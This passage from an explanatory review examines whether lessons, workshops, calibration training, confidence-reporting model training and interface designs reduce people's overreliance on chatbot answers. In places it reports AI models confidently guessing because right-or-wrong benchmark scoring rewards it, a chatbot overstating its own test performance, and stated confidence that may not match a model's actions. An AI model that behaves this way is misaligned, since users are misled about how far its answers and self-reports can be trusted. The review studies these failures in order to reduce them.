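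### What happened to confidence and "I don't know"

Only Puppart and Aru measured people's confidence in their own answers. After each puzzle, students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that their answer was correct. The average was 3.58 with the full lesson and 3.67 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. These ratings don't correspond to probabilities, so they can't show how overconfident the students were. But the lesson did not noticeably reduce students' confidence, even though it made them more willing to reject ChatGPT's answers. They seem to have been about as confident when they rejected its answers as when they accepted them.

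The other experiments measured attitudes to the AI, except that of Koyuturk and colleagues, which reported neither trust nor confidence. Vicente and Matute asked how far people trusted AI in healthcare and how often they thought it had been wrong. Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in generative AI. So did Fan and colleagues, who found that trust fell equally after the game and after the history video. Trust in a chatbot differs from confidence in an answer, so these results don't show whether a warning would have lowered Paul's 90%.

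None of the five studies measured whether people suspended judgment. The Estonian students had to accept ChatGPT's answer or choose another, and the survival tasks required a ranking. Someone who refused to pay Fan and colleagues' chatbot was turning down a request, not admitting ignorance. In the political studies, a rating in the middle of the scale could mean that a person was undecided or held a moderate view.

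Vicente and Matute unintentionally came close to testing whether a warning makes people more willing to leave a question open. In the part of their experiments without AI, five pictures had equal numbers of dark and light cells and therefore no correct diagnosis. The sensible answer was "I can't tell", but participants could only choose positive or negative. In Experiment 1, people who had read "20% wrong" still classified these pictures in line with the AI's earlier bias 45% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had read nothing about its accuracy. In Experiment 2, the figures were 59% with the warning and 66% without it. Neither difference was reliable. A "can't tell" button would have allowed a direct test.

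It is therefore not yet known whether a short lesson on how and when models fail would bring back "I don't know", as Marcoccia and colleagues asked. Their film quiz would be a good way to test this. Some participants could read a general text on language models, others a single sentence saying that chatbots often invent visual details of films, and others nothing. The quiz would need to include questions the chatbot answers correctly, because otherwise someone who rejected every answer would do as well as someone with good judgment. Participants would state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and half of them would take the quiz a month after the lesson. If the specific warning worked, someone like Paul would decline to name Monica's car but would still accept the chatbot's correct answer about who directed the film.

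## What workshops, courses and professional training change

Workshops and courses last for hours or weeks, so they can give students practice at catching ChatGPT's mistakes, while a page of text can only tell students that it makes them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school.

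The pupils learned how language models generate text, why they can give incomplete or wrong answers, and why a fluent answer still needs checking. After the class discussed common faults in chatbot answers, small groups each received a goal and a ready-made prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, sent it and judged the reply. If the reply fell short, they rewrote the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

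Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this.

| Measure | Workshop (76) | No workshop (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
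| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who took the workshop accepted fewer vague prompts, and when they accepted one, they were twice as likely to ask a follow-up question. Their judgments of the chatbot's replies also depended more on whether the prompt was complete, which was sensible because the vague prompts mostly produced poor replies.

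The evidence that the workshop made pupils better at telling good prompts from vague ones is weaker. Clerc and colleagues measured this with d′, counting accepted complete prompts as hits and accepted vague ones as false alarms. The average was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed. Pupils without the workshop lost about four points out of 20 when they replaced a complete prompt with their own, while workshop pupils lost nothing. Asking follow-up questions was associated with better answers only in the workshop group. If Clerc and colleagues are right, practice helped pupils act on flaws they had noticed, which Jones and colleagues' students failed to do. Another possible explanation is that abler pupils wrote better prompts and asked better questions.

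Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but nobody measured how good they were at science. Clerc and colleagues also had to drop 27 workshop pupils who were absent on the day of the test and 19 other pupils who did not finish all six problems. A stronger class or the loss of weaker pupils could explain a one-point difference in the final score, but would less easily explain why one group asked twice as many follow-up questions.

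The workshop's practice tasks covered different subjects from the science problems in the test, so the pupils did apply some of what they had learned to new material. But both the practice and the test began with a ready-made prompt that might be inadequate, whereas pupils at home write their own. In the study, they mostly used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A newer chatbot may ask for missing information itself, which would make the skill of judging whether a prompt is adequate less useful. The pupils never rated their confidence in their final answers, so the workshop's effect on overconfidence is unknown.

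The four-minute text that Puppart and Aru gave to Estonian students did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The better result in France could be due to practice or to the different test. The French pupils could question the chatbot further, while the Estonian students could only accept or reject a screenshot.

### Doctors who followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training

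Professional training can be much longer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference works. The researchers gave 22 doctors unaltered recommendations and planted errors in the other 22 doctors' recommendations for three of the six cases.

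The main score covered more than the final diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's registration, states that doctors would earn points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. Doctors averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with advice containing planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

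These averages understate the harm done by a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on those three cases, their first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Some of those right answers probably came from doctors who never saw the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

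This trial can't show whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice, because it had no untrained group. All the doctors were trained, and the trial compared those who received wrong advice with those who received unaltered advice. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To find out, researchers would have to assign the training at random as well as the errors. The trial therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Patel, who writes the medical newsletter AI-Rx, drew from it, that "the solution isn't better education". It does show that these doctors were far from immune to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, so education alone may not be enough.

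Another trial in Pakistan appears at first to show a large benefit from training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained to use language models scored 71.4% when they could use one and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. The Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), whose researchers worked on the trial, says the training lasted 20 hours and included how to recognise when the AI is wrong. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), American doctors who were given no such course barely benefited from access to a model. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

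But the two groups of doctors differed in more than their training. Those in Pakistan scored 42.6% without AI, so they had much more room to improve than the Americans, who scored 74%. As in the trial with planted errors, all the doctors in the Pakistan trial had taken the course, so the trial measures the benefit of having the model, not of the training. The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it. Some of them must have left out or overruled good advice, so the training did not eliminate under-reliance.

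Knowing the subject also gives partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. With correct suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. A hospital that judged its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore have seen almost no benefit from experience.

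### Courses that raise AI-literacy scores

School courses on AI have produced much larger effects, but on a different outcome, AI literacy. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (October 2026), a meta-analysis, combines 57 results from 16 articles. The average effect was g = 0.892, with an uncertainty range of about 0.55 to 1.24. The statistic g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If one group took a course and the other did not, a g of 0.892 means that the average pupil who took it scores higher than about 81% of those who did not.

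The effect did not vary reliably with the pupils' school level, the year or the type of publication. But the analysis covered only 16 articles, so it could easily have missed real differences between courses.

A higher AI-literacy score doesn't show that pupils handle AI advice any better. A course on how models learn from data should raise scores on a test of that subject, but even a large gain could come without any improvement in judgment. Self-ratings are no better a guide. After the French workshop, pupils' answers to the questionnaire about AI hardly changed, although workshop pupils behaved quite differently from the others. Across all 116 pupils, the correlation between these self-reports and final scores was 0.01. A course could therefore improve judgment without raising self-rated literacy.

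Results from the older field of media literacy are also more modest. *Fostering Media Literacy* (d'Haenens, Vissenberg and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 studies of courses and other interventions, published between 2012 and 2022. Of the 678 effects tested, 43.1% were not statistically significant, 26.5% were small and only 13% were large. The AI courses' average effect of 0.892 is large by the usual conventions, and it would be surprising if it stayed that high once researchers measured a wider range of outcomes.

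### Teaching people to check sources

The older research most relevant to chatbots is on teaching people to judge where information comes from. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies, which had 17,120 participants in total. The average effect was g = 0.42, so the average person who was taught did better than about 66% of those who were not. Lateral reading, the fact-checkers' habit of leaving a page to find out who is behind it, had the largest average effect, at 0.55. The three other approaches, which mostly teach people to examine and compare documents, averaged between 0.35 and 0.42.

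The effect depended on what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge about sources | 0.52 |
| Search behaviour | 0.51 |
| Reasoning about sources | 0.42 |
| Judging whether a source is credible | 0.29 |

The teaching changed how people searched more than it improved their verdicts. Similarly, participants in the French workshop asked twice as many follow-up questions but scored only one point higher out of 20. Better searching leads to better answers only if people find something useful and interpret it correctly. Some of the studies also gave the lowest score to anyone who reached the right verdict without using the strategy they had learned, which exaggerates the benefit of the lessons.

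Fendt and colleagues found that effects varied widely between studies. They estimate that a new course of this kind could have an effect between −0.33 and 1.17, so it could do slight harm. They consider publication bias unlikely, but one of their own checks suggests otherwise. About half of the effects in the analysis were statistically significant, compared with, based on that check, an estimated 16% of all the tests researchers had run. Correcting for bias with another method lowered the average effect from 0.42 to 0.36.

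Longer courses did not have much larger effects. Half of the courses lasted 90 minutes or less, and those spread over several sessions did not do reliably better than single-session courses. Lateral reading may be an exception, as its effect grew by about 0.10 for every additional 100 minutes. Longer practice could matter more here because people have to learn how to search as well as why.

None of the 64 studies used language models. A student who reads laterally starts with a website and looks up its publisher, but a chatbot's answer often has no visible source, so the student first has to find one.

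### How long the skills last and how far they carry over

Few of the studies in Fendt and colleagues' analysis tested people again after a delay. One programme with a later test is CTRL-F, which teaches lateral reading in Canadian schools. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) studied 2,278 pupils who took it. Before the lessons, pupils said they preferred some lateral-reading strategies but rarely used them, and afterwards they used them more. CTRL-F reports in *The Evidence* that use rose from 11% to 59%, and that pupils still had the skills when tested six weeks after the lessons ended.

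These figures come from the programme itself and compare pupils' results with their own earlier ones, so some of the rise may come from taking a familiar kind of test a second time. In Brodsky and colleagues' study, 316 of the pupils were in classes matched with a control class under the same teacher, and 994 took the delayed test. A six-week delay tests memory far better than the few minutes that passed after most short warnings. But pupils who know that a test is about checking sources are reminded to check them, and they won't have that reminder at home.

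The best evidence that the effects of such teaching can last comes from India. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a government agency in the state of Bihar, covering 583 villages and about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18. In some villages, students took a course on health misinformation, with four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks and homework in between. In the others, they took conversational English classes, so that both groups received the same amount of attention.

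At the end of the course, students were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true information from false. Four months later, Amar and colleagues questioned a random sample of 2,059 students again and found an effect of 0.26. They also found an effect of 0.31 for political news, which the course had not covered, so the students had learned more than a list of false health claims. Their parents, who had not attended the classes, also improved.

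Repetition may explain why this course worked when shorter ones had not. An earlier one-hour, face-to-face session in India had no effect, and Amar and colleagues point out that every previous media-literacy experiment in poorer countries had also found no effect. But their course also had state backing, classmates to discuss the material with, and content written for the region, so the experiment can't show whether repetition or one of these other features mattered.

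The effects were also small for an individual student. Four months after the course, the average participant did better than about 60% of the students who had taken English instead. A similar course about chatbots may not achieve as much, because many of the Bihar students held common false beliefs that a teacher could discuss directly. In the control group, for example, 55% believed that exorcism can cure snake bites. Chatbot errors are often about things the user has never thought about, such as Monica's car, and they appear in the middle of a conversation that has been helpful so far.

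### Training people to judge their own certainty

Calibration training addresses overconfidence more directly than courses on AI or on evaluating sources, because it teaches people to judge their own certainty rather than information. Trainees answer many questions or make many forecasts, say how sure they are of each one, and then learn how often they were right.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested calibration training that takes less than 30 minutes. They had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging of the training exercises modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and accuracy. They call the study exploratory, and the result rests on a comparison of matched students, but it suggests that short calibration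 training can help.

Lower confidence after training doesn't always mean better judgment. In one study, training made intelligence analysts better calibrated on one task. On a second task, which offered two options per question, they were already underconfident, and the training made them more so because it simply lowered their confidence. This resembles a warning that makes people distrust all AI advice, except that the analysts came to distrust themselves. In another experiment, people adjusted their confidence in response to false feedback, lowering it when told they were overconfident and raising it when told they were underconfident.

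The kind of feedback also matters. Researchers compared two kinds and found that telling people how well they were doing reduced their overconfidence but did not help them separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Teaching them about the subject of the questions improved that ability but made them more overconfident. For chatbot users, this means that a record of past scores may correct their general level of confidence, but they need knowledge of the subject to tell which answers to doubt. A course would need to supply both, and no course can cover every subject that people ask chatbots about.

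Calibration training also carries over poorly to new subjects. In one experiment, people trained on general questions became better calibrated on those, but little of the improvement carried over to questions about petroleum engineering. The researchers attributed this to people not recognising that the skill applied to the new questions. Paul might likewise become well calibrated in a quiz but not think to rate his confidence when a chatbot names a car.

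People who have had calibration training without AI may still misjudge a chatbot's answer, even if they remember to apply the training. It teaches them how far to trust their own memory, for instance that a vague recollection is right about half the time. A chatbot's fluent, specific reply doesn't feel like a vague recollection, so practice on real chatbot answers would probably help more. People would have to repeat that practice when the model changed, because the level of confidence that suited the old model could be too high or too low for the new one.

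## Training models to state their uncertainty, and what users do with it

Judging a chatbot's answers is hard to practise because its replies give few clues about which ones to doubt. A developer could train the model to supply those clues. Step 3.5 Flash might then have told Paul it didn't know what Monica drives, or that the Fiat was a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right. Such training can help Paul only if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones and he takes notice when it expresses doubt.

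### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, but many facts, such as a stranger's birthday, are arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that a model that imitates its text well will still get many arbitrary facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Their proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of recognising a valid one. A model that can't tell real birthdays from invented ones will also write invented ones, and its error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Monica's car is similar because hardly anyone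 writes about it.

This explains why the model makes mistakes, but not why it names a car instead of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the second stage, post-training, in which developers turn the model into an assistant and compare versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a chance p of naming Monica's car correctly, a guess scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing gets a higher average score even when p is 1%.

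Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets four of them right. Model B scores 64 and Model A scores 60, although Model B gave 36 false answers and Model A gave none. A developer who chose by score would pick Model B. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used right-or-wrong scoring. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each reply from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair reply with made-up facts.

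Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so models that learn from their ratings also learn to sound sure. Web search helps, but when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess. Developers also can't expect to remove every error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right on all possible inputs, and concludes that, if the proof holds, the practical aim is to manage and disclose errors.

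### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the benchmarks that developers already use. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. For a model with a chance p of being right:

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

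This is zero when p(1 − t) = (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p = t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the average score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 and should abstain. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would gain on average by answering if its chance of being right were above about 67%.) Under the new rule, Model A still scores 60, but Model B scores 64 − 3 × 36, or −44.

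Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz used the same rule with t at 0.5, and participants with AI mostly kept answering because they believed they were probably right. A model that wrongly rated its answers as probably right would keep answering too. But participants never found out which answers were wrong, whereas developers can mark thousands of a model's answers during training and adjust the model after each batch.

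If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, the same model can be cautious at 0.9 and guess freely at 0. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testers could check it by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds. India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT are precedents for penalising errors. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can adjust like this, and this change to testing would do little unless the best-known benchmarks adopted it.

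### Training a model to report its confidence

A model could also state a percentage and let each reader set the threshold. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, to do this. The model reads a factual question, reasons in writing, gives an answer and states its confidence p as a number from 0 to 1. A program then checks the answer and calculates a reward:

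- for a right answer, 2p − p²
- for a wrong answer, −p²

The model makes several attempts at each question, and the training algorithm makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. Confident errors receive the lowest rewards, so their frequency falls fastest.

The formula rewards accurate confidence without anyone telling the model what its confidence should have been. If the model states confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, its average reward is q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p². This simplifies to 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. On questions that the model gets right 30% of the time, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27.

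| Llama-3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 86.9% | 40.3% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 52.3 | 4.5 |
| Median confidence in wrong answers | 90% | 20% |

The model became far less overconfident without losing accuracy. Across all five datasets, the share of its wrong answers that it gave with more than 50% confidence fell from 89.9% to 3.5%. The highest remaining share was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it fell from 84.8% to 13.3%.

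A second breakdown in the same paper is less favorable, with 31.0% of the trained model's wrong answers between 50% and 70% confidence and 3.9% above 70%. This conflicts with the first breakdown, but a further check on 500 questions tends to support it. When the model stated about 60% confidence, it was right 38% of the time, and when it stated about 90%, it was right 78% of the time. Training thus removed most of the very confident errors, but readers would still have to discount the model's moderate and high confidence ratings.

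Simpler methods did worse. When Guo and colleagues asked the untrained model to judge whether its own answer was true, the share of wrong answers with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 39.7%, but overall calibration barely improved. Mathematically rescaling the model's stated confidence left more than half of the wrong answers above 50%. Training it to copy ready-made confidence labels reduced that share to 7–9%, but lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points.

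The reward may work well because the model already had information about its own reliability. When Guo and colleagues compared the model's internal states before and after training, they found little change except a clearer link between an existing signal and the number the model wrote. The method also worked on a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, though it mostly reported low confidence. Neither result shows how well the method would work on a leading commercial model.

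In a second version of the training, the model learned to write a warning marker at doubtful steps in its reasoning. After training, 69% of its responses contained the marker. Only 28.5% of all responses were correct, and a reader who discarded every marked response would lose more than a third of the correct ones.

Other kinds of training can undo such gains. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point out that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards makes calibration worse. They add that teaching a model to say "I don't know" may lead it to withhold things it knows, while training it only on correct answers encourages it to guess. In their assessment, training models to express uncertainty reduces the problem but does not end it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also warns that a model's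 stated confidence percentage may have little connection with what it does next.

### How well commercial models judge their own answers

Like people, language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

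Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty varies. In a typical question, the model gets a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and guesses how old they will be when they die. It also states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the real probability did. For the one-year range, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

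Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, the reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average and scored 54.2%, while the other six stated 66.5% and scored 52.8%. As questions got harder, overconfidence rose more than four times as steeply in the other six as in the reasoning models. The training data may have included the life tables, which could have helped the models, and all 11 models date from 2024 or 2025. Even so, good calibration seems achievable on at least some tasks.

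Some older chatbots misjudged their performance even after taking a test. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which a version of Google's Gemini tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. It predicted that it would get about ten right, averaged fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. People who took the same kinds of test usually lowered their estimates afterwards.

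Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same. The change still matters to users, because someone who would have received no answer from Mythos 5 may now get one and must judge whether it is right.

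*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of hard factual questions correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%. If the remaining 27.0% were wrong, then 69% of the answers it gave were right. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is about 33 points per 100 questions. This matches the scoring in Kalai and colleagues' rule with t at 0.5. With t at 0.75, each wrong answer would lose three points and the same answers would score about −21, while a model that always said "I don't know" would score zero. The model might have abstained more if the test had set that higher threshold.

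A model that recalls more facts is not necessarily better at abstaining when it doesn't have the answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but 15th on a measure of how often a model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. Training can improve both at once, since Anthropic describes hallucination in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

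### What people do with a model's stated confidence

There is evidence that most people can't tell when an AI's stated confidence is too high. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photo showed. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right.

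Even an attentive user would struggle to notice a gap of 10 points. To be reasonably sure that an AI claiming 80% confidence is right only 70% of the time, a user would have to check about 80 of its answers. Participants had no feedback and could check the suggestions only against what they knew of the cities. Their failure to notice the gap is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, but it shows that users can't be expected to check for themselves whether a model's confidence is accurate.

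The AI's stated confidence percentages affected how participants used its advice. People with the overconfident AI scored 41% on the experiment's measure of over-reliance, compared with 28% for those with the calibrated AI. People with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the calibrated group, 7.2 in the overconfident group and 6.5 in the underconfident group. All three groups received equally accurate advice and no lesson in using it, so the larger gain came from the calibrated percentages alone.

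In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during practice. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. They followed less wrong advice than the corresponding group in the first experiment, but they also rejected more right advice, and their results did not improve. They could have corrected for the overconfidence by subtracting 10 points from each stated percentage, but they also came to trust the AI's accuracy less, although it was still right 70% of the time. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's flaws likewise became more suspicious of good advice as well as bad.

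A more recent experiment used real language-model answers and had less encouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers with no indication of uncertainty. The others saw uncertainty shown as a single percentage for the whole answer, as a percentage for each step of the argument, or as red highlighting on individual words. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding. The table includes d′, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

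| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy or helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But showing a percentage for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their final answers. Since accuracy didn't change, this probably means they were less overconfident, although a five-point scale can't measure by how much.

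Word-by-word highlighting made people agree with the model more often overall. Showing uncertainty for each step reduced checking. People opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Some may have taken the percentages as a sign that someone had already checked the answer. The quality of the uncertainty estimates matters as well as how they are displayed. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's estimates without adjusting them, and note that such estimates often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an ordinary model's uncertainty estimates, not to well-calibrated ones.

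Wording can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which replies that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that reliable expressions of doubt can make users more accurate. But the same phrase may imply different probabilities when used by models and by people, which *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) examines. If Paul reads "probably a Fiat" as 80% and the model's chance of being right is 55%, he will still be overconfident.

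### Why each remedy may need the other

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. One version states 90% confidence every time. A calibrated version states 90% confidence in 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 30% in the other 50, 15 of which are right. One reader copies every answer, and another writes "I don't know" whenever the AI's stated confidence is below 50%.

| AI's stated confidence | Reader who copies everything | Reader who heeds the percentage |
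|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 60 right, 40 wrong | 60 right, 40 wrong |
| 90% or 30%, well calibrated | 60 right, 40 wrong | 45 right, 5 wrong, 50 "I don't know" |

The outcome changes only if the AI is calibrated and the reader heeds it. That reader avoids 35 wrong answers but gives up 15 right ones, which is worthwhile if mistakes have serious consequences but not in an exam that doesn't penalise them. A reader who adopts the AI's stated confidence is overconfident by 30 points with the first version and by zero with the second.

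The usefulness of teachers' advice also depends on how accurately a model states its confidence. Trent Cash, who led the study that Bittel describes, suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is when a question is important, and distrusting the answer if its confidence is low. That advice would be useful with Llama-3-8B after training. Before training, the model stated an average confidence of about 84% even when it was wrong, so a pupil who followed the advice would usually have felt reassured. Cash acknowledges that chatbots may not judge their confidence accurately, but a pupil can't easily tell whether theirs does.

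However, lessons seem to depend more on calibrated AI than the reverse. Li and colleagues' participants used calibrated percentages well without any lesson, while teaching others about a miscalibrated AI, through a disclosure and feedback rather than a full course, did not improve their results. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that developers should fix how AI states its uncertainty before teachers spend much time on how to read it. Lessons would matter more where readers overlook or misread the stated uncertainty, as some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants may have done.

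Some uses of a model's uncertainty don't depend on the user paying attention to it. If the model declines to answer, Paul can't copy the answer "Fiat" from it. The model can also search for evidence when its confidence is low. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the trained model searched on 48% of questions, mostly those on which it had reported low confidence, and got 41.6% of all questions right, compared with 28.4% for a system that searched on every question. But a search can't settle a question that nobody has written about, and a model that abstains too readily withholds good answers. In those cases, the model has to report its uncertainty to the user.

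A direct test would combine the two remedies. Researchers could give people either a calibrated or an overconfident version of the same model, and teach half of each group how to use its stated confidence. The two versions would need to give identical answers and differ only in the percentages they stated. Participants would report their own confidence and could say "I don't know". If the lesson helped only people with the calibrated version, the benefit of teaching would depend on developers calibrating their models. If people with that version did equally well without the lesson, calibration alone would be enough for them.

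## Product designs that make users think before accepting an answer

A well-calibrated confidence percentage doesn't help a reader who skips it, so some designers change the steps a user takes to get an answer. Paul's chatbot could ask for his own guess before replying, show him a still from the film, show another model's answer beside its own answer of a Fiat, or ask him questions until he worked something out himself. Most of these designs would slow him down, which is partly their purpose.

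### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing is the usual name for designs that withhold an AI's recommendation until the user has waited or committed to a judgment. They are meant to keep people from accepting the recommendation without forming a view of their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such designs reduced over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* concludes that they do so more reliably than explanations, at least when people make separate decisions one at a time.

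*AI Watchdog* also describes a less encouraging study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues note that these people are also the most likely to over-rely on AI. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing made people rely on AI more, and warns of "alert fatigue" among doctors, who stop paying attention to interruptions that come too often.

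One reason for the mixed results may be that answering first keeps people from deferring to an AI only if they believe in their own answer. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 participants answered first, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 35.9% of the time at the highest. This link held after the researchers adjusted for whether the first answer was right, so participants were also less likely to give up a wrong answer when they were confident in it.

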